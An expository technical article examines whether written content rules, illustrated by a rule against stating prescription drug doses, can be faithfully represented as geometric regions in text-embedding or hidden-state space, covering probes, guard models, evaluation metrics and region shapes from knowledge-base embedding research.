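# Can rules written in natural language be faithfully encoded as regions of embedding space?

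## What it means to encode a rule as a region

Organisations that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write rules in ordinary language about what those systems may say. Some safety methods enforce such a rule by converting each text into a vector, a list of numbers that fixes a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A region of that space represents the texts the rule forbids, and software checks whether a new text's point lies inside it. The method can work only as well as the region matches the rule, and a rule's meaning often depends on small words, such as "not" and "unless", that may barely move the point.

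### From text to vector

A text encoder does the conversion. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's. The encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, then computes a vector for each token that reflects the tokens before and after it. The encoder averages these vectors, and a linear map turns the average into a list of 3,072 numbers. This list is the text's embedding, and it has the same length for a sentence as for a long document.

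The numbers get their meaning from training. The trainers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and adjust the encoder until the members of a pair have similar vectors. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Here $x\cdot y$ is the dot product (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results) and $\|x\|$ is the length of $x$. Vectors that point the same way have cosine similarity 1, and perpendicular ones have 0. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. If $s^+$ is the similarity between a query and its partner, and the $s_j$ are its similarities to the other texts in the batch, training lowers the quantity

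$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where the constant $\tau$ sets how heavily close rivals count. The value falls as the partner pulls ahead of everything else. This is contrastive training, and it matters for rules because the encoder learns to separate whatever the training pairs separate. A sentence that gives a drug's dose and a sentence that denies it are both decent matches for a question about the dose. Unless the trainers include the denial as a "hard negative", a deliberately confusable wrong partner, little in the formula pushes the two apart.

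A language model also computes vectors, but it is trained with a different aim, which is to predict the next token. At each layer, it produces a vector called a hidden state for each token it reads or writes. *LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two sentences, one about a merger in which the CEO said the deal was done, and the other about a patient whose surgeon said the procedure was done. Just before the last word, the same few words are likely to come next in both sentences. The hidden states at that position may therefore lie close together, although one sentence is about business and the other is about surgery.

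The two kinds of vector also depend on different text. A hidden state in an ordinary language model depends on its own token and everything before it. In a chatbot, that includes the operator's instructions and the conversation so far, which are not part of an embedding of the reply alone. The two kinds can overlap, though. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with a language model that reads left to right, trains it contrastively, and uses the last-layer hidden state at an end-of-text marker as the embedding. Here, "embedding" means a contrastively trained vector, and "hidden state" means a vector from a language model that still predicts tokens.

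### Half-spaces, polytopes and probes

In a simplified embedding space with two dimensions, the horizontal coordinate might measure how plainly a text states a dose, and the vertical coordinate how far it concerns a prescription drug. (In real encoders, the coordinates have no labels, and a useful direction usually combines many of them.) A sentence giving the dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, is at (0.8, 0.9). A sentence giving the dose of an over-the-counter antacid is at (0.8, 0.1), and a history of metformin's discovery is at (0.1, 0.9). We want to flag only the metformin dose.

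The simplest region is a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. The inequality $w\cdot x > b$ defines it, where the vector $w$ sets a direction and the number $b$ sets how far along it a point must lie. With $w=(1,1)$ and $b=1.2$, the three texts score 1.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so the half-space flags only the metformin dose. But a leaflet containing only antacid doses might sit at (1.3, 0.1) and score 1.4, so it would be flagged too, because a high value on one coordinate can make up for a low value on the other.

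Requiring both the horizontal and vertical coordinates to exceed 0.5 fixes this by excluding the leaflet. The set of points that satisfy several half-space conditions at once is a polytope, and each condition defines one of its facets. In this example, the polytope contains the forbidden texts. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) instead draws the polytope around the permitted texts, so crossing any one facet counts as a violation.

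A probe is a small classifier, usually a single half-space, trained on a model's hidden states. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines a basic version that takes the dot product of $w$ with the hidden state at every token, averages the results, and raises a flag if the average passes a threshold.

### Why people want regions

Probes are used mostly because they require little computation. The usual alternative is a guard model, a language model trained to judge whether a message or reply breaks a policy, which has to process the whole text again. A probe reuses hidden states that have already been computed. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and matched the performance of classifiers based on Google's Gemini models with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Google has since put such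 probes into production. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a roughly millionfold saving in computation for probes that look for high-stakes conversations. Probes are also small. In a preliminary comparison in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a linear probe with 5,377 parameters scored 86.86, while Llama Guard 3, a guard model with eight billion parameters, scored 76.85.

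Probes are also fast. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) reports that its probe ran in under a millisecond, while the model took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate. That probe was a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters, and checking a single half-space takes far less arithmetic.

All of these savings come from reusing hidden states that the monitored model has already produced. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) therefore counts only the probe's own computation in its comparison. A region in the space of a separate text encoder saves less, because the encoder also has to be run.

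Regions have practical advantages besides cost. A half-space consists of one vector, $w$, and one number, so an engineer can sort a few thousand texts by $w\cdot x$ and read the ones on either side of the boundary. This shows how the boundary divides the texts, but doesn't by itself show what $w$ means. Operators can also combine regions by logic. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes software that directs requests to different models and runs its safety checks in parallel with its other checks. The operator can join the results with AND and OR, for instance to apply strict jailbreak detection only to financial queries. Adding a region also doesn't change the language model's weights. In the system proposed in *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each written policy has its own entry, and inserting or removing one doesn't change the others, though a new policy still needs alignment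 on a few examples.

### A rule and five test texts

Under the rule "Do not state the dose of a prescription drug unless the user is a verified clinician," three facts determine whether a chatbot's reply is allowed: whether the reply states a dose, whether the drug is prescription-only, and whether the user is a verified clinician. The rule forbids the reply when the first two are true and the third is false.

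These facts come from different sources. Whether the reply states a dose can be determined from its text. Whether a drug needs a prescription depends on the text and on the country's law, which changes. The user's status is in an account record and may not appear in the reply. If a user writes "I'm a nurse", the text mentions their status but doesn't establish it, because the rule requires it to be "verified".

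Software agents built on language models are known to commit violations that depend on facts outside the text. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that every model evaluated still committed them when the relevant state was hidden from the model. The failures clustered in categories such as hidden limits on the audience, where the outgoing message does not show the attribute that determines whether it breaks the rule.

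Five cases make the rule's demands concrete.

| Case | Reply | User | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | "The usual starting dose of metformin is 500 mg twice a day." | Member of the public | Forbidden |
| Negation | "The usual starting dose of metformin is not 500 mg twice a day." | Member of the public | Permitted |
| Exception | Same words as the base case | Verified clinician | Permitted |
| Purpose | "For the nurse in your novel: the usual starting dose of metformin is 500 mg twice a day." | Member of the public | Forbidden |
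| Paraphrase | "People beginning metformin generally take half a gram in the morning and again in the evening." | Member of the public | Forbidden |

The base and negation cases form a minimal pair, two texts that differ in one small respect that changes the rule's verdict. Even for this pair, we must decide whether texts that rule out one figure "state the dose" before we can draw a region. In the table they do not, but a cautious hospital might decide that they do, and it would then need a different region.

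The purpose case keeps the verdict of the base case because the rule makes no exception for fiction, and people other than the novelist's readers would also learn the dose. If the rule included "except in fiction", the verdict on the same reply would reverse. A verdict depends on both the rule and the case, so a region fitted to one version of a rule may be wrong for the next.

A crude filter that flags any reply containing a drug name and "mg" gets the base and purpose cases right and the other three wrong. Of those three, the paraphrase is the only one it fails to flag, and embeddings may struggle with it too. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 embedding models on phrases such as "5 kilograms" to see whether closer quantities had more similar vectors. On average, the models ordered 68% of comparisons correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.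 Similarity tended to follow spelling. For example, both of the models they examined most closely placed "2.5 kilograms" nearer to "7.5 kilograms" than to "3 kilograms". A full sentence about metformin gives an encoder more context than these bare measurements, but its handling of a rewording from "500 mg" to "half a gram" would still need to be tested.

### Faithful encoding and three separate questions

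A region encodes a rule faithfully if whether a text falls inside it matches the rule's verdict for every text in a stated class, however the text is worded. The class might be "single-sentence English replies about medicines". Without a stated class, the claim can't be tested. Faithfulness is stricter than accuracy because one wrong verdict within the class is enough to refute it. A region that scores 99% on test texts from the class is therefore unfaithful, and one with a perfect score may still be unfaithful because the class contains texts that nobody tested.

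If the encoder assigns the same vector $v$ to a forbidden text and a permitted one, no region can classify both correctly, whatever its shape and however much training data is available. A region that contains $v$ flags both texts, and a region that doesn't contain $v$ passes both.

The base and exception cases are such a pair. The two replies have identical words and therefore identical embeddings, so no region in a space of reply embeddings can encode the full rule. The designer has to supply the missing fact separately. One way is to write the user's verified status into the text that the encoder processes. Another is to check the account record with ordinary code and use the region only to recognise replies that state a prescription dose. A probe on the chatbot's own hidden states may have access to the user's status if the operator's instructions mention it, because those instructions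 come before the reply and can affect every hidden state in it.

Language models rarely map different inputs to exactly the same point. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that under standard random initialisation and training, different prompts give different final hidden states with probability one. They then ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions, although rounding the numbers to save memory can create some. So in principle, the final hidden state nearly always retains the information in the prompt.

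Two texts can have distinct vectors, however, without those vectors being usefully far apart. For any half-space, the scores of two texts can differ by at most $\|w\|$ times the distance between their vectors, so two very close points leave hardly any room for a boundary between them. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example of a headline saying that polar bear DNA may help fight obesity. One encoder gave the headline a cosine similarity of 0.82 to a paraphrase and 0.94 to its negation. With every vector scaled to length 1, the paraphrase is 0.60 from the headline and the negation only 0.35. A region containing everything within a fixed distance of the headline therefore cannot include the paraphrase without also including the negation. Eight of the nine encoders compared placed the negation closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth had a tie.

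It helps to keep three questions apart when a region gives a wrong verdict.

1. Does a suitable region exist? For a finite list of distinct points the answer is trivially yes, since one could draw a tiny ball around each forbidden point. The question gets its bite once the designer restricts the shape, or wants verdicts on texts that nobody has listed.
2. Does the encoder carry the distinction, in the sense of arranging texts so that the fact in question shows up in their vectors in a usable way?
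3. Has the fitted boundary found the distinction, or has it settled on something that merely went along with it in the training data, such as the string "mg"?

All three failures look the same from the outside but need very different remedies. Two experiments suggest how to tell the second from the third. Cao left the encoders unchanged and gave more weight to the coordinates that best separated paraphrases from negations. Performance on negation improved significantly, so the vectors already contained information that plain cosine similarity underused. Opitz and Michail tried something similar for measurements, fitting a linear model to the differences between vectors, but the share of correct orderings on held-out data rose only from 66.9% to 68.4%. In that case the encoder seems to be the main problem, although a curved boundary might have captured more than the linear model did.

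If the encoder is at fault, it has to change. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) gave an encoder extra contrastive training on negated and hedged sentences. Before this training, the encoder gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 to a sentence calling global warming a hoax and 0.78 to one saying there was no doubt about it. Afterwards, the similarities were 0.39 and 0.85.

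### How to measure a region

Ordinary accuracy gives partial credit to a region that misses the details a rule depends on. A region that gives both texts in every minimal pair the same verdict still gets half of the texts right. Accuracy on minimal pairs is a better measure because it counts a pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. That region then scores zero, and random guessing scores 25%. Truong and colleagues use a score of this kind on NevIR, a retrieval benchmark, where their original encoder scored 8.1%, well below chance. One can also keep the content fixed and vary the rule. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image guardrails, trains on groups that each contain an image, a policy that should block it, and a policy that should allow it.

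AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen forbidden text scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance. Because it covers all possible thresholds, it measures how well the direction $w$ ranks texts overall, but not how well the region performs at the threshold used in deployment.

The standard measure for this is the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. It is the share of forbidden texts the region catches when $b$ is set so that it flags 1% of permitted texts. This rate can be low even when AUROC is high. The probe design that McKenzie and colleagues preferred had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, yet at 1% false positives their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations. The best language-model monitor caught 55%. When violations are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can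 make most flags wrong. If a thousand replies in a million break the rule, a region with the probe's rates would catch 430 violations and wrongly flag 9,990 permitted replies, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

The last measure, the label flip rate, is the share of original texts for which at least one paraphrase lands on the other side of the threshold. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), which uses this measure, shows a guard model that gave one polite refusal a safety score of 0.98 and another 0.41, with the threshold at 0.5. The rate tends to rise with the number of paraphrases per original, so two rates are comparable only if the testers used similar numbers.

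A low flip rate alone is weak evidence that a region encodes a rule, since a region that flags nothing never flips. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) makes the same point about language models that judge an agent's conduct against a written policy. Their verdicts should stay the same when someone rewords the policy and change when someone makes it stricter, but a judge that ignores the policy also passes the rewording test. A region must classify the paraphrase case the same way as the base case and the negation case differently, with the same boundary and threshold.

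## What each region shape can express

The first thing to decide about a region is its shape. The rule against stating prescription doses joins its conditions with "and" and "not", which each correspond to an operation on regions. Let $A$ be the region of replies that state a dose and $B$ the region of replies about a prescription drug. Replies in both regions form the intersection $A\cap B$, and replies in at least one form the union $A\cup B$. Replies that state no dose form the complement of $A$, which is everything outside $A$.

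A family of shapes is closed under an operation if applying the operation to its members always gives another member. If the family isn't closed, the operation can produce a region outside it, which may be harder to store, fit and inspect.

### Shapes under "and", "or" and "not"

If a half-space encodes a rule, another half-space encodes its negation ("not"), because the complement of $w\cdot x>b$ is $w\cdot x\le b$. Joining two such rules with "and" usually gives a wedge, which is a polytope with two facets and not a half-space.

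The intersection of two polytopes is another polytope, defined by the conditions of both. A point lies outside a polytope if it fails any one condition, so the complement is a union of half-spaces, one per facet, and is generally not a polytope.

A box is a polytope whose facets are all perpendicular to the coordinate axes, so it is defined by a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate. The intersection of two boxes is also a box, with the larger of the two lower limits and the smaller of the two upper limits on each coordinate. *Fully Geometric Multi-Hop Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs With Transitive Relations* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2025) points out that the complement of a box is a union of half-spaces rather than a box. In a space with 3,072 coordinates, that union can include up to 6,144 half-spaces.

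Another drawback of boxes for text is that their sides must be parallel to the coordinate axes, whereas a half-space can face in any direction. Rotating the whole space leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so the contrastive training formula doesn't favor aligning a property such as "states a dose" with any one coordinate.

A ball contains every point within a fixed distance of a centre, which makes it a natural way to collect "texts like this example". Two overlapping balls intersect in a lens, and the outside of a ball isn't a ball. For many text encoders, though, the choice between balls and half-spaces makes no difference. If every embedding $x$ has length 1 and the centre is $c$, then

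$$\|x-c\|^2=1+\|c\|^2-2\,c\cdot x$$

so lying within a given distance of $c$ is the same as having $c\cdot x$ above some threshold. Among vectors of length 1, every ball picks out the same texts as some half-space.

| Shape | "And" gives | "Or" gives | "Not" gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | A polytope | Usually a non-convex region | A half-space |
| Ball | A lens | Usually a non-convex region | Everything outside the ball |
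| Box | A box | Usually a non-convex region | A union of half-spaces |
| Polytope | A polytope | Usually a non-convex region | A union of half-spaces |
| Convex cone | A convex cone | Substitute: the smallest cone containing both | Substitute: the polar cone |
| Linear subspace | A linear subspace | Substitute: the smallest subspace containing both | Substitute: the orthogonal complement |

A region is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. All six shapes are convex. In *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?*, Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert (2018) argue that regions need some restriction of this kind for software to store them compactly and learn them efficiently. Without it, a region in a high-dimensional space tends to overfit when training data is limited.

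But convexity conflicts with "not". If a region and its complement are both convex, a flat boundary separates them, and since together they fill the whole space, each must be a half-space. The intersection of two half-spaces usually isn't a half-space, so no family of convex shapes is closed under both "and" and "not", apart from trivial ones such as a single half-space and its opposite side. Finite unions of polytopes are closed under "and", "or" and "not", but they aren't always convex. A designer who wants convex regions therefore has to do part of the logic outside the geometry or accept a substitute for the complement.

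### Doing part of the logic outside the geometry

*QUERY2BOX* (Ren, Hu and Leskovec, 2020) takes the first approach to "or". Its system answers questions about a knowledge graph, a database of facts linking named things, such as "Geoffrey Hinton is a citizen of Canada". It represents each named thing as a point and each question as a box. The answers are the points inside the box. When a question contains "and", a trained network combines the boxes for its parts into a smaller box.

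The union of two boxes usually isn't a box, so Query2Box first rewrites the question as a list of alternatives, each of which uses only "and". A rule such as "states a dose, and the drug is an opioid or a sedative" would become two: "states a dose, and the drug is an opioid" and "states a dose, and the drug is a sedative". Each alternative gets its own box, and the distance from a point to the whole question is its distance to the nearest box. Any formula built from "and" and "or" can be rewritten this way, but the list can become long. A rule that uses "and" to join three choices, each with four options, becomes 64 alternatives.

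Ren and colleagues also proved that a single simple shape would need many parameters to handle "or". Suppose $M$ questions have answers that don't overlap, and "or" may join any selection of them. The family of shapes must then be able to pick out all $2^M$ selections, so its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can split in every possible way, must be at least $M$. For half-spaces, balls and boxes, the VC dimension grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. Ren and colleagues found 13,365 such questions in FB15k, a standard test graph with 14,951 named things, so a question's embedding would need nearly as many numbers as the graph has things.

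On FB15k, Query2Box ranked 48.4% of correct answers in the top three, compared with 38.6% for an earlier system that rewrote questions the same way but represented each one as a point. Ren and colleagues tested only answers that depend on facts missing from the training graph, so an error may come from a wrong guess about a missing fact rather than from the limits of the shape.

Query2Box cannot express negation. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf add a limited form of it for questions such as "European countries that are not in the EU". They keep one box for European countries and another for EU members, and train the system so that answers lie near the first box and outside the second. No region represents "not in the EU" by itself. They argue that questions rarely need such a region, because negation nearly always narrows a positive condition, such as being a European country.

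An exception in a written rule, such as "unless the user is a verified clinician", usually removes cases from a prohibition and has no use without that prohibition. A filter can use two membership tests to check whether a text lies inside the prohibition's box and outside the exception's box. The set of texts it flags doesn't have to be convex.

Lack of closure is often a minor problem for a filter, but it matters more when someone has to compare regions. One rule is at least as strict as another if its forbidden region contains the other's. Checking this for two boxes takes two comparisons per coordinate. If each rule is a union of boxes, the check is much harder because it requires working out whether several boxes jointly cover another.

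### Substitutes for the complement

A convex cone contains every sum of its members with non-negative weights. It therefore contains all positive multiples of each member, which suits cosine similarity because only a vector's direction counts. The usual substitute for the complement of a cone $C$ is its polar cone:

$$C^\circ=\{x : x\cdot y\le 0\ \text{ for every } y\in C\}$$

The polar cone of a convex cone $C$ is the set of vectors at least 90 degrees away from everything in $C$. *Orthologics for Cones* (Leemhuis, Özçep and Wolter, 2020) suggests that the dot product measures similarity. If so, the polar cone contains whatever isn't properly similar to any member of $C$. Taking the polar cone behaves like "not" in several ways. The result is always a convex cone, taking it twice gives back $C$ (if $C$ includes its boundary), and only the zero vector can be in both $C$ and its polar cone.

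Using the polar cone as negation leaves a gap between $C$ and "not $C$". In the plane, let $C$ be the quadrant where both coordinates are zero or more. Its polar cone is the opposite quadrant, and the point (−1, 2) lies in neither. If $C$ is instead the half-space $w\cdot x\ge 0$, its polar cone is a single ray in the direction of $-w$, so a probe with its threshold at zero would leave nearly every text outside $C$ undecided if its designer used this kind of negation. An undecided zone is sometimes useful because it can represent missing information, but the operator still has to choose whether to block undecided texts, let them through or send them to a person.

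The substitute for "or" causes a different problem. The union of two cones usually isn't a convex cone, so Leemhuis and colleagues use the smallest convex cone that contains both. Suppose three rays lie in the plane, with $B$ at 0 degrees, $A$ at 45 and $D$ at 90. The smallest convex cone containing $B$ and $D$ is the quadrant between them, which contains $A$, so "A and (B or D)" gives the ray $A$. But $A$ meets $B$ and $D$ only at zero, so "(A and B) or (A and D)" gives the zero vector. The two formulas are equivalent in ordinary logic, so with cones like these, a drafter could change a filter's verdicts by rearranging a sentence without changing its meaning.

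An earlier design by Özçep, Leemhuis and Wolter avoids this by allowing only axis-aligned cones, in which each coordinate is non-negative, non-positive, zero or unrestricted. The rearrangement is then valid again, although the models need more dimensions. But a thing in these models may still belong neither to $C$ nor to "not $C$", as Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues (2024) note in *Knowledge Base Embeddings*.

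Linear subspaces, such as lines and planes through the origin, behave much the same way. The substitute for "or" is the smallest subspace containing both original subspaces, and the substitute for "not" is the set of vectors perpendicular to everything in the subspace. Lines at 0, 45 and 90 degrees break the same law as the three rays. Birkhoff and von Neumann built quantum logic on subspaces of this kind. Subspaces also have a practical problem for text. Any subspace smaller than the whole space has zero volume, so an embedding will almost never lie exactly in it, and a filter has to flag vectors close to it instead.

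Lourenço, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *BoxLitE*, define a substitute complement for boxes. They wanted convex regions throughout so that training would be a convex optimisation problem, in which every local minimum is also a global one. Every named thing has a point whose coordinates lie between $-s$ and $s$. If a box runs from $L$ to $U$ in some coordinate, its complement box runs from $-s-L$ to $s-U$. (A small margin, left out here, keeps neighbouring boxes from touching.)

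With $s=4$, a box from −3 to −1 has a complement box from −1 to 5. Applying the formula again returns the original box. The operation also reverses containment, as "not" should. If every opioid is a prescription drug, then anything that isn't a prescription drug isn't an opioid. A point at −3.5 lies in neither box, and BoxLitE treats its membership as unknown.

The formula can also produce a complement that overlaps the original box. A box from −1 to 1 has a complement from −3 to 3, which contains it, so a point at 0 would be both in the category and not in it. Lourenço and colleagues rule this out by reserving one coordinate for each category and requiring the box's midpoint there to be at most $-s/2$. Then $L+U\le -s$, so the box's upper end $U$ is at most $-s-L$, where the complement begins. The box and its complement therefore don't overlap in that coordinate, which is enough to keep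 them from overlapping at all.

### When geometry matches logic

These designs come from research on knowledge bases, which contain facts about named things, such as "codeine is an opioid", and general statements, such as "every opioid is a prescription drug". An embedding method gives each thing a point and each category a region. The fact holds in the geometry if codeine's point lies in the opioid region, and the general statement holds if the opioid region lies inside the region for prescription drugs. If everything in the knowledge base holds, researchers call the embedding a geometric model of it.

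Bourgaux and colleagues collected and unified the properties that one might want:

- A method is sound if a knowledge base that has a geometric model never contradicts itself.
- It is complete if every knowledge base that is free of contradiction has a geometric model.
- A model has entailment closure if everything that follows from the knowledge base holds in it.
- A model is weakly faithful if everything that holds in it is consistent with the knowledge base.
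- It is strongly faithful if everything that holds in it follows from the knowledge base.

In the codeine example, entailment closure requires codeine's point to lie in the region for prescription drugs. The two statements above neither imply nor rule out that aspirin is a prescription drug, so a model that also places aspirin's point in that region may still be weakly faithful, but it isn't strongly faithful.

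Soundness can fail when a region is allowed to be empty. ELEm represents both categories and named things as balls, and a named thing's ball may have radius zero. That ball is then empty, so it lies inside every region. Bourgaux and colleagues show that ELEm can therefore satisfy both "$a$ is an $A$" and "there are no $A$s". Anyone who used such a method to check a rulebook for contradictions could miss one.

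A model with both entailment closure and strong faithfulness agrees exactly with the knowledge base, so it is the logical counterpart of a faithful encoding. But strong faithfulness is often undesirable for facts, because it prevents the model from predicting new ones. Bourgaux and colleagues therefore recommend strong faithfulness for general statements and only weak faithfulness for facts. A text filter needs similar room to generalize, since it must judge texts that nobody listed in advance.

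A method can be faithful if some faithful model exists for every consistent knowledge base, and it is guaranteed to be faithful if every model it produces is faithful. Convex regions can be strongly faithful for a useful logical language, but they aren't guaranteed to be. In practice, training may settle on a different region even when a suitable one exists.

Of the nine methods that Bourgaux and colleagues compared, only convex regions and axis-aligned cones could be even weakly faithful, and neither had been implemented. None of the seven implemented methods was complete. BoxLitE has since improved on this by turning each general statement into linear inequalities that the solver must satisfy. For "every $B$ is a $C$", the limits of box $B$ must lie within those of box $C$ in every coordinate. Lourenço and colleagues show that the resulting embedding is guaranteed to be weakly faithful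 and to satisfy everything that follows from the general statements. Facts affect only the quantity that the solver minimises, so the solution may not satisfy every listed fact.

### Which rules convex regions can represent

Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert proved the broadest positive result for convex regions. It covers quasi-chained rules, which are if-then rules that can mention several things, but each condition can share at most one variable with the conditions before it. The dose rule fits if we write it as "if reply $R$ states a dose of drug $D$, $D$ is prescription-only, $R$ goes to user $U$, and $U$ is unverified, then $R$ is forbidden". Each condition after the first shares only one of $R$, $D$ and $U$ with the earlier ones.

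The proof constructs the regions from a finite situation in which all the rules hold. Each of the $m$ things in that situation gets its own axis, so their points are (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, …, 0) and so on. The region for a category is the convex hull of its members' points, meaning the set of all their weighted averages. The region for a relation between two things, such as "$R$ goes to $U$", is the convex hull of the vectors formed by joining each related pair's vectors end to end. None of the things' points is a weighted average of the others, so no named thing falls in the region of a category it doesn't belong to.

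The rules must also hold at points where no named thing lies, because a new thing might appear there. This is why the restriction on shared variables matters. In the rule "nobody may both write and audit the same person's records", for example, both conditions mention the same two people. Two clinicians who each write their own records and audit the other's obey this rule. If they are placed at 0 and 1 on a line, the region for "writes" contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the region for "audits" contains (0, 1) and (1, 0). These pairs are the diagonals of a square, so two convex regions must both contain its centre, (0.5, 0.5). A new person at 0.5 would then both write and audit their own records, which breaks the rule. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert use the same arrangement of points to show that convex regions can't represent every consistent rulebook, and changing the positions or adding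 dimensions doesn't help.

This version of the dose rule treats "unverified" as a separate category. As Leemhuis and colleagues point out about this kind of negation, quasi-chained rules can require that nobody is both verified and unverified, but not that everyone is one or the other. The prohibition would therefore not apply to a user whose point lies in neither region, a gap similar to the one the polar cone leaves.

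*Strong Faithfulness for ELH Ontology Embeddings* (Lacerda, Ozaki and Guimarães, 2023) gives a stronger guarantee for a narrower language. It proves that convex regions can be strongly faithful for normalised $\mathcal{ELH}$, which has "and" and statements such as "mentions some prescription drug", but no "not". The result holds only with enough dimensions, and one is not enough. In one dimension, convex regions are intervals, and if three intervals share a point, two of them always cover the third. So if a single text has three properties, one of those properties can never occur without at least one of the other two.

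BoxLitE's theorem covers $\text{DL-Lite}^{\mathcal{H}}$, a language that can state that one category lies inside another or that two categories don't overlap. The language doesn't allow "and" among a statement's conditions, because that tends to make the optimisation non-convex. It therefore can't express "States a dose and concerns a prescription drug, so forbidden". The dose rule needs both "and" and "not", and neither of these two theorems covers it as written.

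### Any Boolean rule from the corners of a cube

If a rule depends only on a fixed list of yes/no facts, there is a much simpler construction. With $k$ facts, each combination of answers is a corner of a $k$-dimensional cube, with coordinate 1 for yes and 0 for no. For the dose rule, let the coordinates stand for "states a dose", "prescription drug" and "verified clinician". The only forbidden corner is (1, 1, 0), and the half-space

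$$x_1+x_2-x_3>1.5$$

contains it and no other corner. The forbidden corner scores 2, and the others score at most 1.

The same method works for any corner $c$. We set $w_i=1$ where $c_i=1$ and $w_i=-1$ where $c_i=0$, and let $n$ be the number of 1s in $c$. The score $w\cdot x$ equals $n$ at $c$ and drops by 1 for every fact that differs, so $w\cdot x>n-\tfrac12$ holds only at $c$. To encode a whole rule, we cut off each forbidden corner this way. What remains is a polytope that contains every permitted corner and no forbidden one. A polytope can therefore express any Boolean rule on the $k$ facts, with at most one facet per forbidden corner. Chen and colleagues' polytope is arranged in the same way.

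Often far fewer facets are enough, because a fact that doesn't matter to a prohibition can have weight 0. Without the exception for clinicians, for instance, the rule would forbid both (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the single condition $x_1+x_2>1.5$ cuts off both. So we need only one facet for each alternative in the list that Query2Box's rewriting would produce. "Or" is awkward for boxes drawn around forbidden texts, but it only adds facets to the polytope around the permitted ones.

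Some rules need the maximum. Suppose a reply must include a safety warning exactly when it states a dose. With coordinates for "states a dose" and "includes a warning", the forbidden corners are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the permitted ones are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The two pairs lie on crossing diagonals, so no half-space contains both forbidden corners and neither permitted one, and the polytope needs two facets.

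A rule that forbids every combination with an odd number of yes answers needs $2^{k-1}$ facets for $k$ facts, or 512 for ten, because each facet can exclude only one forbidden corner. If a half-space contained two forbidden corners and no permitted ones, the two corners would differ in some fact. Changing that fact at either corner gives an even number of yes answers, which is permitted, so the change would have to lower the score both times. But it raises the coordinate at one corner and lowers it at the other, so if one score falls, the other rises by the same amount. Written rules seldom look like this, since most forbid a few combinations of facts and then make exceptions.

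### When the encoder has already placed the points

In all of these constructions, the designer can choose where the points go. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert give each object its own axis. Lacerda and colleagues place objects at the corners of a cube by encoding the relevant facts in the coordinates. Query2Box and BoxLitE adjust points and boxes together during training. A text encoder, in contrast, fixes the vector for every text before anyone writes the rule. The theorems show that the shapes are expressive enough if the points are placed suitably, but they don't show that an encoder places texts that way.

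What a region can express depends heavily on how freely points can be transformed before the region test. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert propose an extension in which each relation uses its own function to move points into another space first. Every knowledge base that is satisfiable in some finite situation then has a convex model, because the function can output 1 for the combinations that should count and 0 for all others, and the region can be the single point 1. They call this model uninteresting because the function alone determines which combinations count. Similarly, if a network is trained to output the result of applying a rule, the rule is easy to represent as a region of those outputs, but the difficulty then lies entirely in training the network.

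The cube construction can still be useful with a fixed encoder if, for each of the $k$ facts, some linear function of the embedding is near 1 when the fact holds and near 0 when it doesn't. A weighted sum of linear functions is linear, so each facet of the cube's polytope corresponds to a half-space in the embedding space, and the resulting polytope has no more facets than the original.

If each output may be off by up to $\delta$, the error in the score of a facet with $k$ facts can reach $k\delta$. Guaranteeing the right verdict requires $k\delta<\tfrac12$, so each output must be within about 0.17 of the correct value for three facts and within 0.05 for ten. If the software instead compares each output with 0.5 and combines the yes/no answers in code, errors of just under 0.5 don't change the verdict, however many facts there are. Separate thresholds solved the antacid leaflet problem in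 the same way.

This favours drawing a separate boundary for each fact and applying the rule's logic in code, over drawing one boundary for the whole rule. However, the designer then needs labelled examples for each fact. Both approaches also fail if the encoder doesn't make the facts readable. One such fact is the user's verified status, which has to come from outside the reply.

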